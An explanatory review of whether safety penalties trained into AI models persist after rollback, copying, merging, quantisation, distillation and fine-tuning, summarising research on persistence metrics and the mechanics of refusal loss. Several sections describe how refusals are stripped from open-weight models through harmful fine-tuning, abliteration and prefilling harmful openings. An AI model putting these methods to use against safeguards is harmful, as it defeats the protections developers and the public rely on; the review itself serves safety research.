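# Do training-time penalties survive rollback, copying and fine-tuning of AI models?

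## What a training-time penalty leaves in a model

A training-time penalty is one that developers apply to some behaviour while they train an AI model, so that the finished model shows that behaviour less often. The behaviour might be giving instructions for a weapon or, in a robot, knocking over a cup. The penalty ends with training, but it leaves a change in the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does with any input. Developers and users routinely train models further, return to older versions, copy them, blend them and swap one for another. Any of these can weaken or undo what a penalty achieved, and the people who run the model afterwards may not notice. A regulator who saw a model refuse dangerous requests in spring may want to know whether the model running under that name in autumn still would.

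### Weights, checkpoints and fine-tuning

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of matrices, and outputs a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Most of the model's weights are the entries of those matrices. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each intended to improve the model's score on a batch of examples. The training software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. A rollback replaces the current weights with an earlier checkpoint or a reconstruction of one.

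Most of the computing usually goes into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a small, specialised dataset, and developers generally apply penalties at this stage. Their customers also fine-tune models. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, since its weights are free to download and modify, and some companies let clients fine-tune a closed model through an online service.

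Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so it produces a complete new set. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer numbers. They freeze each original matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA. A matrix in GPT-3 can have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, the two together hold fewer than 100,000. B starts at zero, so the addition has no effect before training. Applying this method to some of the matrices shrank the file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, although running the model still requires the original weights.

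A developer can keep BA as a separate file or merge it into W₀. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA from the merged weights gives W₀ back. A penalty trained this way may therefore amount to one small file, which anyone who holds the original weights can load or leave out.

### Ways of penalising behaviour

In reinforcement learning the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. To penalise harm, developers add a second grade. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the usual objective:

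maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

Here x is a prompt, y the model's answer, r a score for helpfulness and c a score for harm. E stands for the average over prompts and answers, and d is the highest average harm the developers accept. The limit applies to the average, so an occasional harmful answer does not break it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) starts from a stricter requirement, that every answer to every prompt stay within the limit, but replaces it with an average because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to meet it.

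Dai and colleagues turn the limit on average harm into a penalty. Training maximises E[r − λ(c − d)], where r scores helpfulness, c scores harm, d is the limit and λ is the weight given to harm. The weight rises while average harm exceeds d and comes down when harm falls below d. A simpler scheme fixes λ in advance and maximises r − λc. The researchers tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme ones improved helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and the moderate ones, 1 and 2, still did worse than a weight that changed during training. After three rounds of training Alpaca-7B, a small language model, with the changing weight, the share of its answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The trained model answers prompts without using the harm score or λ.

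*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward OpenAI used for GPT-5. The reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, each scored from 0 to 1, whereas Dai and colleagues use subtraction. A severe violation scores 0 for safety, so the reward is 0 however helpful the answer is. A borderline violation loses only part of the reward. With invented numbers, a helpful but borderline answer that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety gets a reward of 0.4. A refusal that points to a safe alternative, with scores of 0.6 and 1, gets 0.6, so training will favour it.

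In preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns directly from their choices, without a separate grader. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that each step of its method raises the likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The more wrongly the model currently ranks the pair, the larger the update. A pair that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely changes the weights, so the updates become small once the model has learned the preference. The rejected answer becomes improbable, but a language model of this kind gives every possible text some probability above zero.

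In supervised training on refusals, developers show the model dangerous requests paired with suitable refusals and raise the probability of those refusals. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, every other answer, including compliance, becomes less likely. The supervised stage that Yuan and colleagues describe shows how a written policy can be trained into a model's weights. They add OpenAI's safety policy to a prompt, have a reasoning model respond, and record its reasoning and answer. They then train on the prompt without the policy, paired with the recorded response, so the finished model has to follow the policy without seeing it.

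Unlearning aims to make a model unable to do something by removing the underlying knowledge or ability. One simple version uses arithmetic on weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a "task vector" as the weights after fine-tuning on a task minus the weights before. Subtracting that vector from the original model lowers its performance on the task. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) calls this task forgetting. Unlike the other methods, subtraction uses no penalty, but it produces the same kind of result.

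### The penalty goes, the update stays

All these methods end in the same simple equation:

W₁ = W₀ + D

W₀ is the model's weights before the penalty, W₁ is its weights after it, and D is the difference, the sum of every small training step in between. The penalty acted during training, and all that remains of it afterwards is D, a very long list of small numbers, none of them labelled as a safety measure. D also reflects more than the penalty. In the training Dai and colleagues ran, each step served both helpfulness and harmlessness, so D combines the effects of both. Many such methods also penalize the model for moving far from the probabilities it originally gave to answers, which keeps the new model close to the old one except where the other scores pull it away.

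A learned habit can also be narrower than the rule that produced it. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to do household tasks with a coffee mug in the way, and penalized it for tipping the mug. Under one standard safe-learning method, violations jumped when the task changed from closing a tap to pushing a button, and again when the button task returned, even though the penalty stayed in force throughout. Coursey and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. The model seems to have learned a way of closing taps that happened not to tip the mug, and much less of a general rule about mugs. Another method, which subtracted five times the penalty from the reward and protected weights important to earlier tasks, avoided the jump but completed 14% of tasks, compared with 85% for the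 standard method.

Penalties and safeguards applied outside the weights, by contrast, do not change D. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) announces two products built on the same underlying model. In Fable, separate AI classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and pass them to an older model. In Mythos, Anthropic lifts some of these safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), also from Anthropic, confirms that the two products still share one model. A penalty on harm can also be applied outside the weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model frozen and weighs reward against this penalty while the model writes its answer. Account bans are external too. If a company fine-tunes a model on its own servers, the filter in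 front of the model stays in place, but a thief who copies the weights gets D without the filter.

### What later operations do to the update

The equation lets us work out what happens to D when someone later changes or copies the model. In the table, E is the update from a later round of fine-tuning, and F is the update to another model trained from the same starting weights.

| Operation | Weights afterwards | Effect on D |
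|---|---|---|
| Rollback to before the penalty | W₀ | Removed |
| Fine-tuning | W₀ + D + E | Still in the sum, with a further update on top |
| Exact copy | W₀ + D | Kept in full |
| Merging, here an equal average | W₀ + ½D + ½F | Halved and mixed with another update |
| Quantisation | W₀ + D, rounded | Kept roughly; rounding can swallow small entries |
| Distillation | The student's own weights | Not carried over; some of its effect may be |
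| Replacement | Unrelated weights | Never present |

Merging combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, without further training. Quantisation stores weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Both leave D partly in place, but its effect on behaviour may not shrink in proportion, so half of D may suppress nearly all of the behaviour or hardly any of it.

Fine-tuning has the least predictable effect. If it exactly reversed the penalty's changes to the weights, the result would be a rollback. In practice, its effect depends on the next developer's data, perhaps medical questions or a company's support messages, and it may leave the suppressed behaviour as it is, bring it back or suppress it further. Fine-tuning can bring the behaviour back without reversing the penalty's changes, because very different sets of weights can produce much the same behaviour.

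For the same reason, a penalty can have some effect beyond the weights it was trained into. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn to refuse by imitating the teacher's refusals, even though it may have a different size and layout that the teacher's D would not fit. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), which studies models that match images with text, gives a reason to expect fine-tuning to have similar effects on different models. It compares how fine-tuning shifts the match between images and descriptions, using a measure on which 1 means two shifts have the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Different models fine-tuned on the same task scored 0.473 on average, while one model fine-tuned on different tasks scored only 0.227, so the task shaped the change in behaviour more than the choice of model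 did.

### The persistence score

To compare these operations one needs a number for how much of a penalty's effect is left. Let B₀ be the rate of the penalised behaviour before the penalty, B₁ the rate after it, and B₂ the rate after the later operation, all measured on the same prompts. The persistence score is

P = (B₀ − B₂) / (B₀ − B₁)

The score is the fraction of the penalty's original reduction that remains. It adapts a measure that *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) applied to behaviour written directly into weights.

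In a hypothetical example, a model gives harmful answers to 40% of test prompts before the penalty and 2% after it. A customer then fine-tunes the model on unrelated material, and the rate rises to 21%. The penalty had lowered the rate by 38 percentage points, and 19 points of that reduction remain, so P = 19/38 = 0.5. A score of 1 means the whole effect survived, and 0 means none of it did. P can also fall outside this range. It would be about −0.13 if the rate had risen to 45%, above where it started, and about 1.05 if the rate had fallen to zero.

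P should be reported with the rates behind it, because models with the same score can differ greatly in how often they give harmful answers. A model that goes from 4% to 0.2% and back to 2.1% also has P = 0.5, but it gives a tenth as many harmful answers as the model in the example. If the penalty had little effect, the denominator is small and chance differences between test runs can change P a lot. Measuring B₀ also requires a copy of the model from before the penalty. For a closed model, usually only the developer has that copy, so an outside tester can measure little besides B₂.

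### Behaviour, weights and identity

P shows only whether the behaviour is still suppressed. Checking whether the weight change is still there requires access to the weights, ideally including W₀ and W₁ for comparison. Whether this is the same model or a descendant of it is a separate question of lineage, the recorded or inferred tree of which model's weights came from which.

The answers can differ for the same model. A fine-tuned model may contain all of D and still misbehave as much as the original did before the penalty. A replacement from another company may refuse every dangerous request in the test although it never contained D, because its own developers penalised the same behaviour. An exact copy released under a new name may look like a different model, but it has the same weights and behaviour.

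An auditor who runs only a refusal test will therefore pass a well-behaved substitute. Model substitution means serving a different or altered model under the name the customer asked for, and detecting it takes other evidence, such as a fingerprint or an attestation. A fingerprint is a natural or planted feature of the weights or outputs that identifies a model and its descendants. An attestation is a signed statement of which software and weights are running. Such evidence can establish that the weights are the ones an evaluator tested earlier, but measuring how often they produce the penalised behaviour still requires a test.

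## How much of a penalty survives fine-tuning

In tests, fine-tuning has left the effects of penalties almost intact, erased them, and occasionally made a model safer than before. Much depends on the new training data. People who try to remove an open-weight model's refusals generally succeed, but ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data for other purposes has far less predictable results.

### Deliberate tampering

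*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with roughly 0.6 to 8 billion weights each. Two methods fine-tune the model on harmless data, and six fine-tune it on harmful data in different forms. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and disturbs the model's internal signals while it answers. For each pairing of model and method, the study searched 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%.

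The study measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer to a dangerous request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Under the most effective tampering, all 21 models scored above 0.74. Models of 7 to 8 billion weights without a special defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller trial, a few larger models were no more resistant. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under a method that brought its 8-billion-weight relative to 0.83.

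These figures are not persistence scores, because calculating P also requires the rate of harmful behaviour before the penalty. The collection allows a rough substitute, since it includes several models both with and without the post-training in which developers teach refusals. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and the version without post-training averaged 0.84, so a little of the difference may have survived. Among the Llama 3 models, the post-trained versions scored higher. They refused about as often as the others after tampering, but answered harmful requests better.

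Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist such attacks. One of them, trained with a method called CRL, had a worst-case score of 0.87, against 0.88 for the undefended model. It did somewhat better after harmless fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 against 0.35. Another, trained with TAR, had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but it had lost much of its ability before any tampering. It scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, where the undefended model scored about 0.45. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but it still scored only 0.24 when the grading ignored format.

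Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models each and found none that withstood the whole set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some helped against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data. When tuned for that attack, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Two defences were tuned this way, and every version of them had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82 after full-strength LoRA fine-tuning. A claim that a safeguard resists tampering therefore means little unless it includes the amount of tampering. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

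### Why lost capability matters

The 10% cap excludes models that comply with everything but can no longer do much. Without it, the search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced one whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model might agree to help with a weapon and then give useless instructions, and counting it as a successful attack would overstate the danger. The cap relies on one test to represent general ability, which seems reasonable because when MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions each fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases.

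Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, combine the two quantities by multiplication:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous questions × rate of compliance

One study measured the safety gap in Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights, using questions about dangerous biology. It multiplied how much a model knew by how often it complied, and the safety gap is the difference in this product before and after someone removes the safeguards. The gap was wider in larger models because they knew more and also complied once their refusals had gone.

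The persistence score, P, doesn't reflect this difference. Suppose two models each complied with 95% of dangerous requests before a penalty, 2% after it and 90% after tampering. Both have a P of about 0.05. If the smaller model answers 40% of the hazardous questions correctly and the larger one 80%, their effective dangerous capabilities after tampering are 0.36 and 0.72, so the larger model's is twice as high.

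### Accidental erosion

In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken safety training even when the data contained nothing harmful. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers, and both models gave more harmful answers on average afterwards. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model on the same two collections with safety-related questions removed. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. Compliance rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset.

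In a control experiment, Fraser and colleagues kept the datasets' questions but replaced the answers with the Llama model's own. Training on these answers raised the model's compliance far less than training on the original ones, and one pass through the Dolly questions lowered it. The mechanics of fine-tuning were the same in both cases, so they cannot account for most of the damage, which suggests that the content of the data does.

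GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, became less harmful after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's online service. The service's log showed a safety evaluation, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI adds protections during or after the customer's training. A customer of such a service cannot tell how much of the result comes from the original penalty and how much from protections added later.

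*SafeTune* (2026) covers 16 combinations of four models and five other kinds of harmless data: mathematics, code, medicine, law and the general Dolly set. Safety often declined, but the amount varied with both model and subject. The largest difference between an original model and its fine-tuned version was 64.5 percentage points in average refusal rate across seven tests. Training on code had a negligible effect on one model and a larger effect on others, so a developer cannot predict the damage from the subject alone and has to test each fine-tuned model.

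Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, even found that fine-tuning sometimes made harmful answers rarer. Their version of Qwen-3-4b gave harmful answers to 27% of unsafe questions at the start and to 8.5% after they trained it on school mathematics. In most of their models, harmfulness rose during the first one or two passes through the training data and then fell, whereas Fraser and colleagues had seen compliance rise or stay level as training went on. Grading may explain part of the disagreement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted answers that a classifier judged harmful, and a model can comply with a dangerous request without saying anything harmful. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on Alpaca and measured both harmfulness and compliance, harmful answers became rarer between the first and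 fifth pass while compliance increased overall.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives the clearest example of a penalty's effect being lost completely. The researchers started with a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals they had removed. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers passing between the model's layers, to recognise harmful answers. They then penalised the model whenever the probe detected harm, refitting the probe as the model changed. One model trained this way scored 0.09 on StrongREJECT over 40 dangerous prompts, then 0.83 after further training on 400 harmless conversations.

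The copy without refusals had scored 0.76 under a slightly earlier version of the same grader, so the persistence score is about

P = (0.76 − 0.83) / (0.76 − 0.09) = −0.10

No measurable effect of the penalty was left. The other three models trained against probes also lost their safety. Ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, given the same 400 harmless conversations, went only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that their penalty was a small update on top of a model that complied, and that later training overrode it. When 20% of the conversations were harmful, the ordinary model rose to 0.86 and lost its advantage.

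The two kinds of safety training ranked in the opposite order under abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress the internal signal most closely associated with refusing. Abliteration raised the score of ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, but it changed the scores of models trained against continuously refitted probes by no more than 0.07. Those models had little refusal to suppress, because they rarely refused outright and tended to reinterpret a dangerous request as a harmless one or produce garbled text. A penalty that survives one operation may fail completely under another, so testers have to try each one.

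### When the penalty stays in force

In all these experiments, the penalty ended before the later training began. Coursey and colleagues kept theirs on during later training, which should be an easier test. Besides the arm that had to avoid tipping a mug, they trained a two-legged and a four-legged simulated robot to run without exceeding a speed limit. The robots occasionally lost or regained legs and had to learn to run again under the same limit.

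The standard method that let the arm tip the mug again after a change of task is called constrained policy optimisation, or CPO. It caps the expected cost but has no mechanism for preserving what the robot learned earlier. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, supplies one. After the robot has learned task A, the software estimates how much each weight mattered to it. Training on task B then minimises

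L(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ is the weight's estimated importance, which is high if a small change to the weight would greatly alter the probabilities of the actions the robot took on task A. λ sets the strength of the protection. With λ = 2, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 1 to the total if its importance is 100, but only 0.01 if its importance is 1. Training can therefore change the unimportant weights to learn the new task.

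EWC preserves whatever the robot has learned, including unsafe behaviour. Without a penalty for violations, it produced costs nearly as high as ordinary training did for the two-legged robot, and higher costs for the four-legged one. Safe EWC, the version Coursey and colleagues favour, also subtracts the cost from the reward, so that the behaviour it preserves is safer to begin with.

| Robot | Method | Average total cost | Performance |
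|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | CPO | 496 | Reward 1,536 |
| Two-legged runner | Safe EWC | 393 | Reward 1,631 |
| Four-legged runner | CPO | 886 | Reward 2,709 |
| Four-legged runner | Safe EWC | 312 | Reward 2,690 |
| Arm with mug | CPO | 68,818 | 85% of tasks completed |
| Arm with mug | Safe EWC | 25,014 | 14% of tasks completed |

The cost is the number of moments above the speed limit for the runners and the total degrees of tilt for the mug, so it can only be compared between results for the same robot. Safe EWC's clearest success is the four-legged runner, which had about a third of the cost and almost the same reward. The two-legged result is weaker, because Safe EWC's five runs varied by more than the difference between the methods. The arm's lower cost is hard to attribute to better memory, because an arm that seldom completes its task may also seldom come near the mug.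 Another method had an even lower cost, 18,057, and completed 1% of tasks.

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost directly to the training error instead of subtracting it from the reward. The two-legged robot's results were then identical, to the last printed digit, to those of EWC with no penalty, so the added term apparently had no influence on the weights. A penalty can thus be present in the training code and have no effect on the model. This is another reason to measure B₁, the rate of violations just after the penalty, before asking how much of the effect persists.

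### Measuring persistence well

The measured persistence of a penalty can vary between fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed. Fraser and colleagues trained the same Llama model for four passes on the same data with the same settings, and it fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. If the rate had been 95% before the penalty and 45% after it, these two seeds would give persistence scores of 0.44 and 0.26. Answers from a single model can vary too. One fine-tuned model, given the same request twice, refused once and complied once. A tester therefore needs several training runs, and several answers to each prompt if users will receive randomly varying answers.

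Measuring only at the end of training hides how quickly a safeguard failed. A model that holds out for 400 steps and then collapses may finish with the same score as one that fails at step 50, but it takes far more effort to break. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore test models every 100 steps during 500 steps of harmful fine-tuning. At each point they multiply safety by capability, and then they add up the products over the whole run:

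tamper resistance integral = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The result depends on whether the two are multiplied before or after averaging over the run. If a model has perfect safety and no capability in the first half of the run, and the reverse in the second half, multiplying at each moment and then averaging gives 0, because the model was never safe and capable at the same time. Averaging each quantity first and then multiplying would give 0.25.

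Among the 11 models Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, the version of Llama 3 8B defended with TAR scored lowest, at 0.145. Its safety averaged 0.917 over the run, but its capability averaged only 0.144, much as Hossain and colleagues found. The best defended model scored 0.321, and an undefended model from a slightly newer release scored 0.316. Each test used only 100 questions, so a measured accuracy near 50% could be off by about ten percentage points, and the 0.005 gap between those two models is too small to be meaningful. The integral also lacks a baseline from before the penalty, so a model that never learned the biology counts as safe because it gets the questions wrong, whether or not anyone penalised it. The integral is useful for comparing how models hold up under attack, but P is still needed to measure how much a particular penalty contributed.

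Loss of capability can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3-4b on multiple-choice science questions, and its harmfulness score rose from 27% to 49%. When they read the answers, they found that the model had begun answering open-ended dangerous questions with single letters, many of which the automatic grader had marked as unsafe. They recommend checking whether the answers are coherent alongside every safety score. The results also depended on the test prompts. After training on mathematics, a larger Llama model appeared safer than the original on one set of unsafe prompts and less safe on another.

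Even a perfect result leaves room for a substantial failure rate. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives no harmful answer to 300 independent prompts. If its true rate of harmful answers were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.00994

With a clean result on 300 independent prompts, the tester can rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.5%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. A clean result on 40 prompts, the number in the probe experiment, would give a bound of about 7%, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. Thirty rewordings of each of ten questions are not 300 independent prompts, because a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse most of the others.

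The bound also applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. If all 300 were plain requests in English, it does not cover requests in another language or prompts an attacker has refined over many attempts. It also does not cover the next model a customer produces from the same data with a different random seed.

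## Why further training weakens a learned penalty

Researchers disagree about why training on harmless data can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Some attribute this to the new data, some to the words or weights that safety training changed, and some to the far larger pre-training that came before. Their explanations lead to different predictions about which data is dangerous, how quickly safety fails and how easily it comes back.

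### Gradient conflict

For each training example, the software computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight for how much the error on that example would change if that weight moved slightly. Each training step uses the gradient to move the weights and reduce the error. Two examples conflict when a step that improves the model on one makes it worse on the other. If some harmless examples conflict with examples of refusal, learning them would undo part of the penalty, and a developer could keep the model safe by leaving them out.

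Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested that prediction on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on two copies they had given extra refusal training, one with 256 examples and the other with about 10,000. They fine-tuned each model on 100 examples from Alpaca, chosen either at random or for low conflict. They ranked conflict by two published methods, one of which measures how closely an example's gradient resembles that of openly harmful data. The table gives the percentage of dangerous requests that each model answered unsafely after fine-tuning.

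| Model before fine-tuning | Low conflict, first ranking | Low conflict, second ranking | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.7 | 66.7 | 76.2 |
| 256 extra refusals | 54.2 | 61.8 | 83.0 |
| 10,000 extra refusals | 54.6 | 70.6 | 63.4 |

The original model started at 6.2% and the other two at zero, so no selection of training data kept any of them safe. Guo and colleagues call the damage from low-conflict and random data comparable, but 54% is well below 83%. Conflict seems to affect how much safety a model loses, but a model can lose most of its safety without training on the highest-conflict examples.

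In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked at the size of the gradient instead of its direction. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly. Qwen-2.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest-gradient examples, 12.7% with random examples, and 5.8% with examples that had medium-sized gradients. The order was the same for Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are far below those in the table, but they trained at a lower learning rate and used different test requests.

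Many of the large-gradient examples were classification tasks or questions with very short answers. A chat model tends to answer at length, so a one-word target produces a large error whatever the subject. Bach and colleagues also checked whether large gradients pointed back towards the model's weights before safety training. The correlations were modest in parts of the final layer, between 0.18 and 0.41, and there was no effect in the middle layers. A large gradient is therefore a useful warning, but weak evidence that the example directly reverses the penalty.

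Fine-tuning may also override safety training when the two datasets are similar. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists this among the data-based explanations. Similarity and gradient conflict both concern which examples do damage, but neither explains why refusals are so much easier to lose than other skills.

### The first few words

One reason may be that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of 330 dangerous requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers also fed harmful answers to this model and its pre-trained version, and compared the probabilities that each gave to every next token. The two models differed strongly over the first few tokens and much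 less over the rest.

The probability of a whole answer shows why this can be enough to make a model look safe:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

Suppose the first token of a harmful answer has probability 0.01, and the rest would follow it with probability 0.9. The whole answer then has probability 0.009. If fine-tuning raises the first probability to 0.8 and leaves the second unchanged, the answer's probability rises to 0.72. In this example, the penalty had made the model less likely to start a harmful answer but had not reduced its ability or inclination to continue one.

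Ordinary training does little to extend a learned penalty beyond the opening of an answer. People write example refusals that refuse from the start, so these examples don't show a model stopping partway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always starts with an apology hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalized for continuing one. How far the effect extends depends on the training method, though. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of an answer.

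When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%. The pre-trained model, which had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully without a supplied opening, but only 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot".

Fine-tuning acts most strongly on the same few tokens. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on 100 harmful examples, the first tokens had the largest errors and the largest gradients, because the model had learned to open with a refusal and the examples opened with compliance. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

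To test whether the early tokens were responsible, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with a strong restraint on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest. After harmful training, the rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the restraint. After training on Samsum, a harmless set of dialogue summaries, it was 3.2% with the restraint and 23.4% without, and the restrained model learned to summarise almost as well. This is the strongest evidence for the shallow account because limiting changes to the early tokens, the supposed cause, largely removed the effect.

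Shallow safety training doesn't explain the differences between models. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's safety training was also concentrated in the first tokens, but ordinary fine-tuning on Samsum raised its rate of harmful answers only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Shallow training makes a model's safety behavior easy to remove, but something else must determine whether fine-tuning on a particular dataset removes it.

### Output routing

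Guo and colleagues propose that a model learns to recognise harmful content during pre-training, and that safety training connects this recognition to a refusal. Fine-tuning then disturbs the connection, mostly in the last layers, but leaves the recognition in place.

Their main tool is Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's probabilities are to small changes in its weights. For each test prompt they compute g, the gradient of the logarithm of the probability of a refusal, and then average:

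F = average of g gᵀ

For a small change Δ in the weights, ΔᵀFΔ is the average squared change in that log-probability. A large value means that a tiny step in that direction greatly changes how likely the model is to refuse. The same calculation with correct answers to science questions measures how sensitive an ordinary skill is to weight changes.

In the starting model, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions, averaged over parts of the network. Refusal training lowered the sensitivity of refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After training on 100 harmless examples, the sensitivity of refusals in the final layer rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science answers. Because F, the sensitivity measure, uses squared changes, the same small step in that layer would now move the log-probability of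 a refusal about 3.3 times as far as before the harmless examples, and that of a science answer about 1.1 times as far.

The behaviour partly fits this picture. The model with 256 extra refusals went from 0% to 85.7% unsafe answers after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the worst result in the study. The two copies of Qwen2.5-7B with extra refusal training ended at 72.4% and 67.5%. Other abilities declined less, though the worst-hit Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, still fell from 66.5% to 52.5%. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the same 100 examples left that model at 24.5% unsafe answers, and 5,000 examples brought it to 58.8%.

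Some of the 11.2-fold rise in sensitivity may be a result of the lost refusals, so it is hard to interpret the rise as their cause. When a model gives a refusal nearly all the probability, the gradient on that refusal is small, and it grows as the refusal becomes less likely.

Guo and colleagues then copied internal signals between the models while they processed a dangerous request. Copying the final layer's signal from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the answer begins, restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing over complying. This was expected, because the first token depends almost entirely on that signal. Copying signals from earlier layers had a weaker effect, which is more informative and suggests that much of the damage happens late in the network.

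A further test decoded the signals at each layer into words. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended higher. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found related evidence in models that had already started to give harmful answers. When the researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the internal signals at that marker separated harmful from harmless text, more clearly as the answer got longer. A model can evidently detect harmful text while it continues to write it.

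If the recognition survives, refusals should be easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Forcing answers to open with an apology cut the rate of unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% without any training, but this is weak evidence because Qi and colleagues got a larger reduction in a pre-trained model that had never learned to refuse. The quick relearning also needs a comparison, because any capable model might learn to refuse from ten examples.

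Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) make a similar comparison in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They trained models on safe answers for different numbers of steps, then on unsafe answers until the models' safety scores were back near the original level, and then on safe answers again. The models began this last stage with similar scores, but those with more initial safety training relearned faster. A model can thus have a persistence score near zero and still retain some effect of the penalty.

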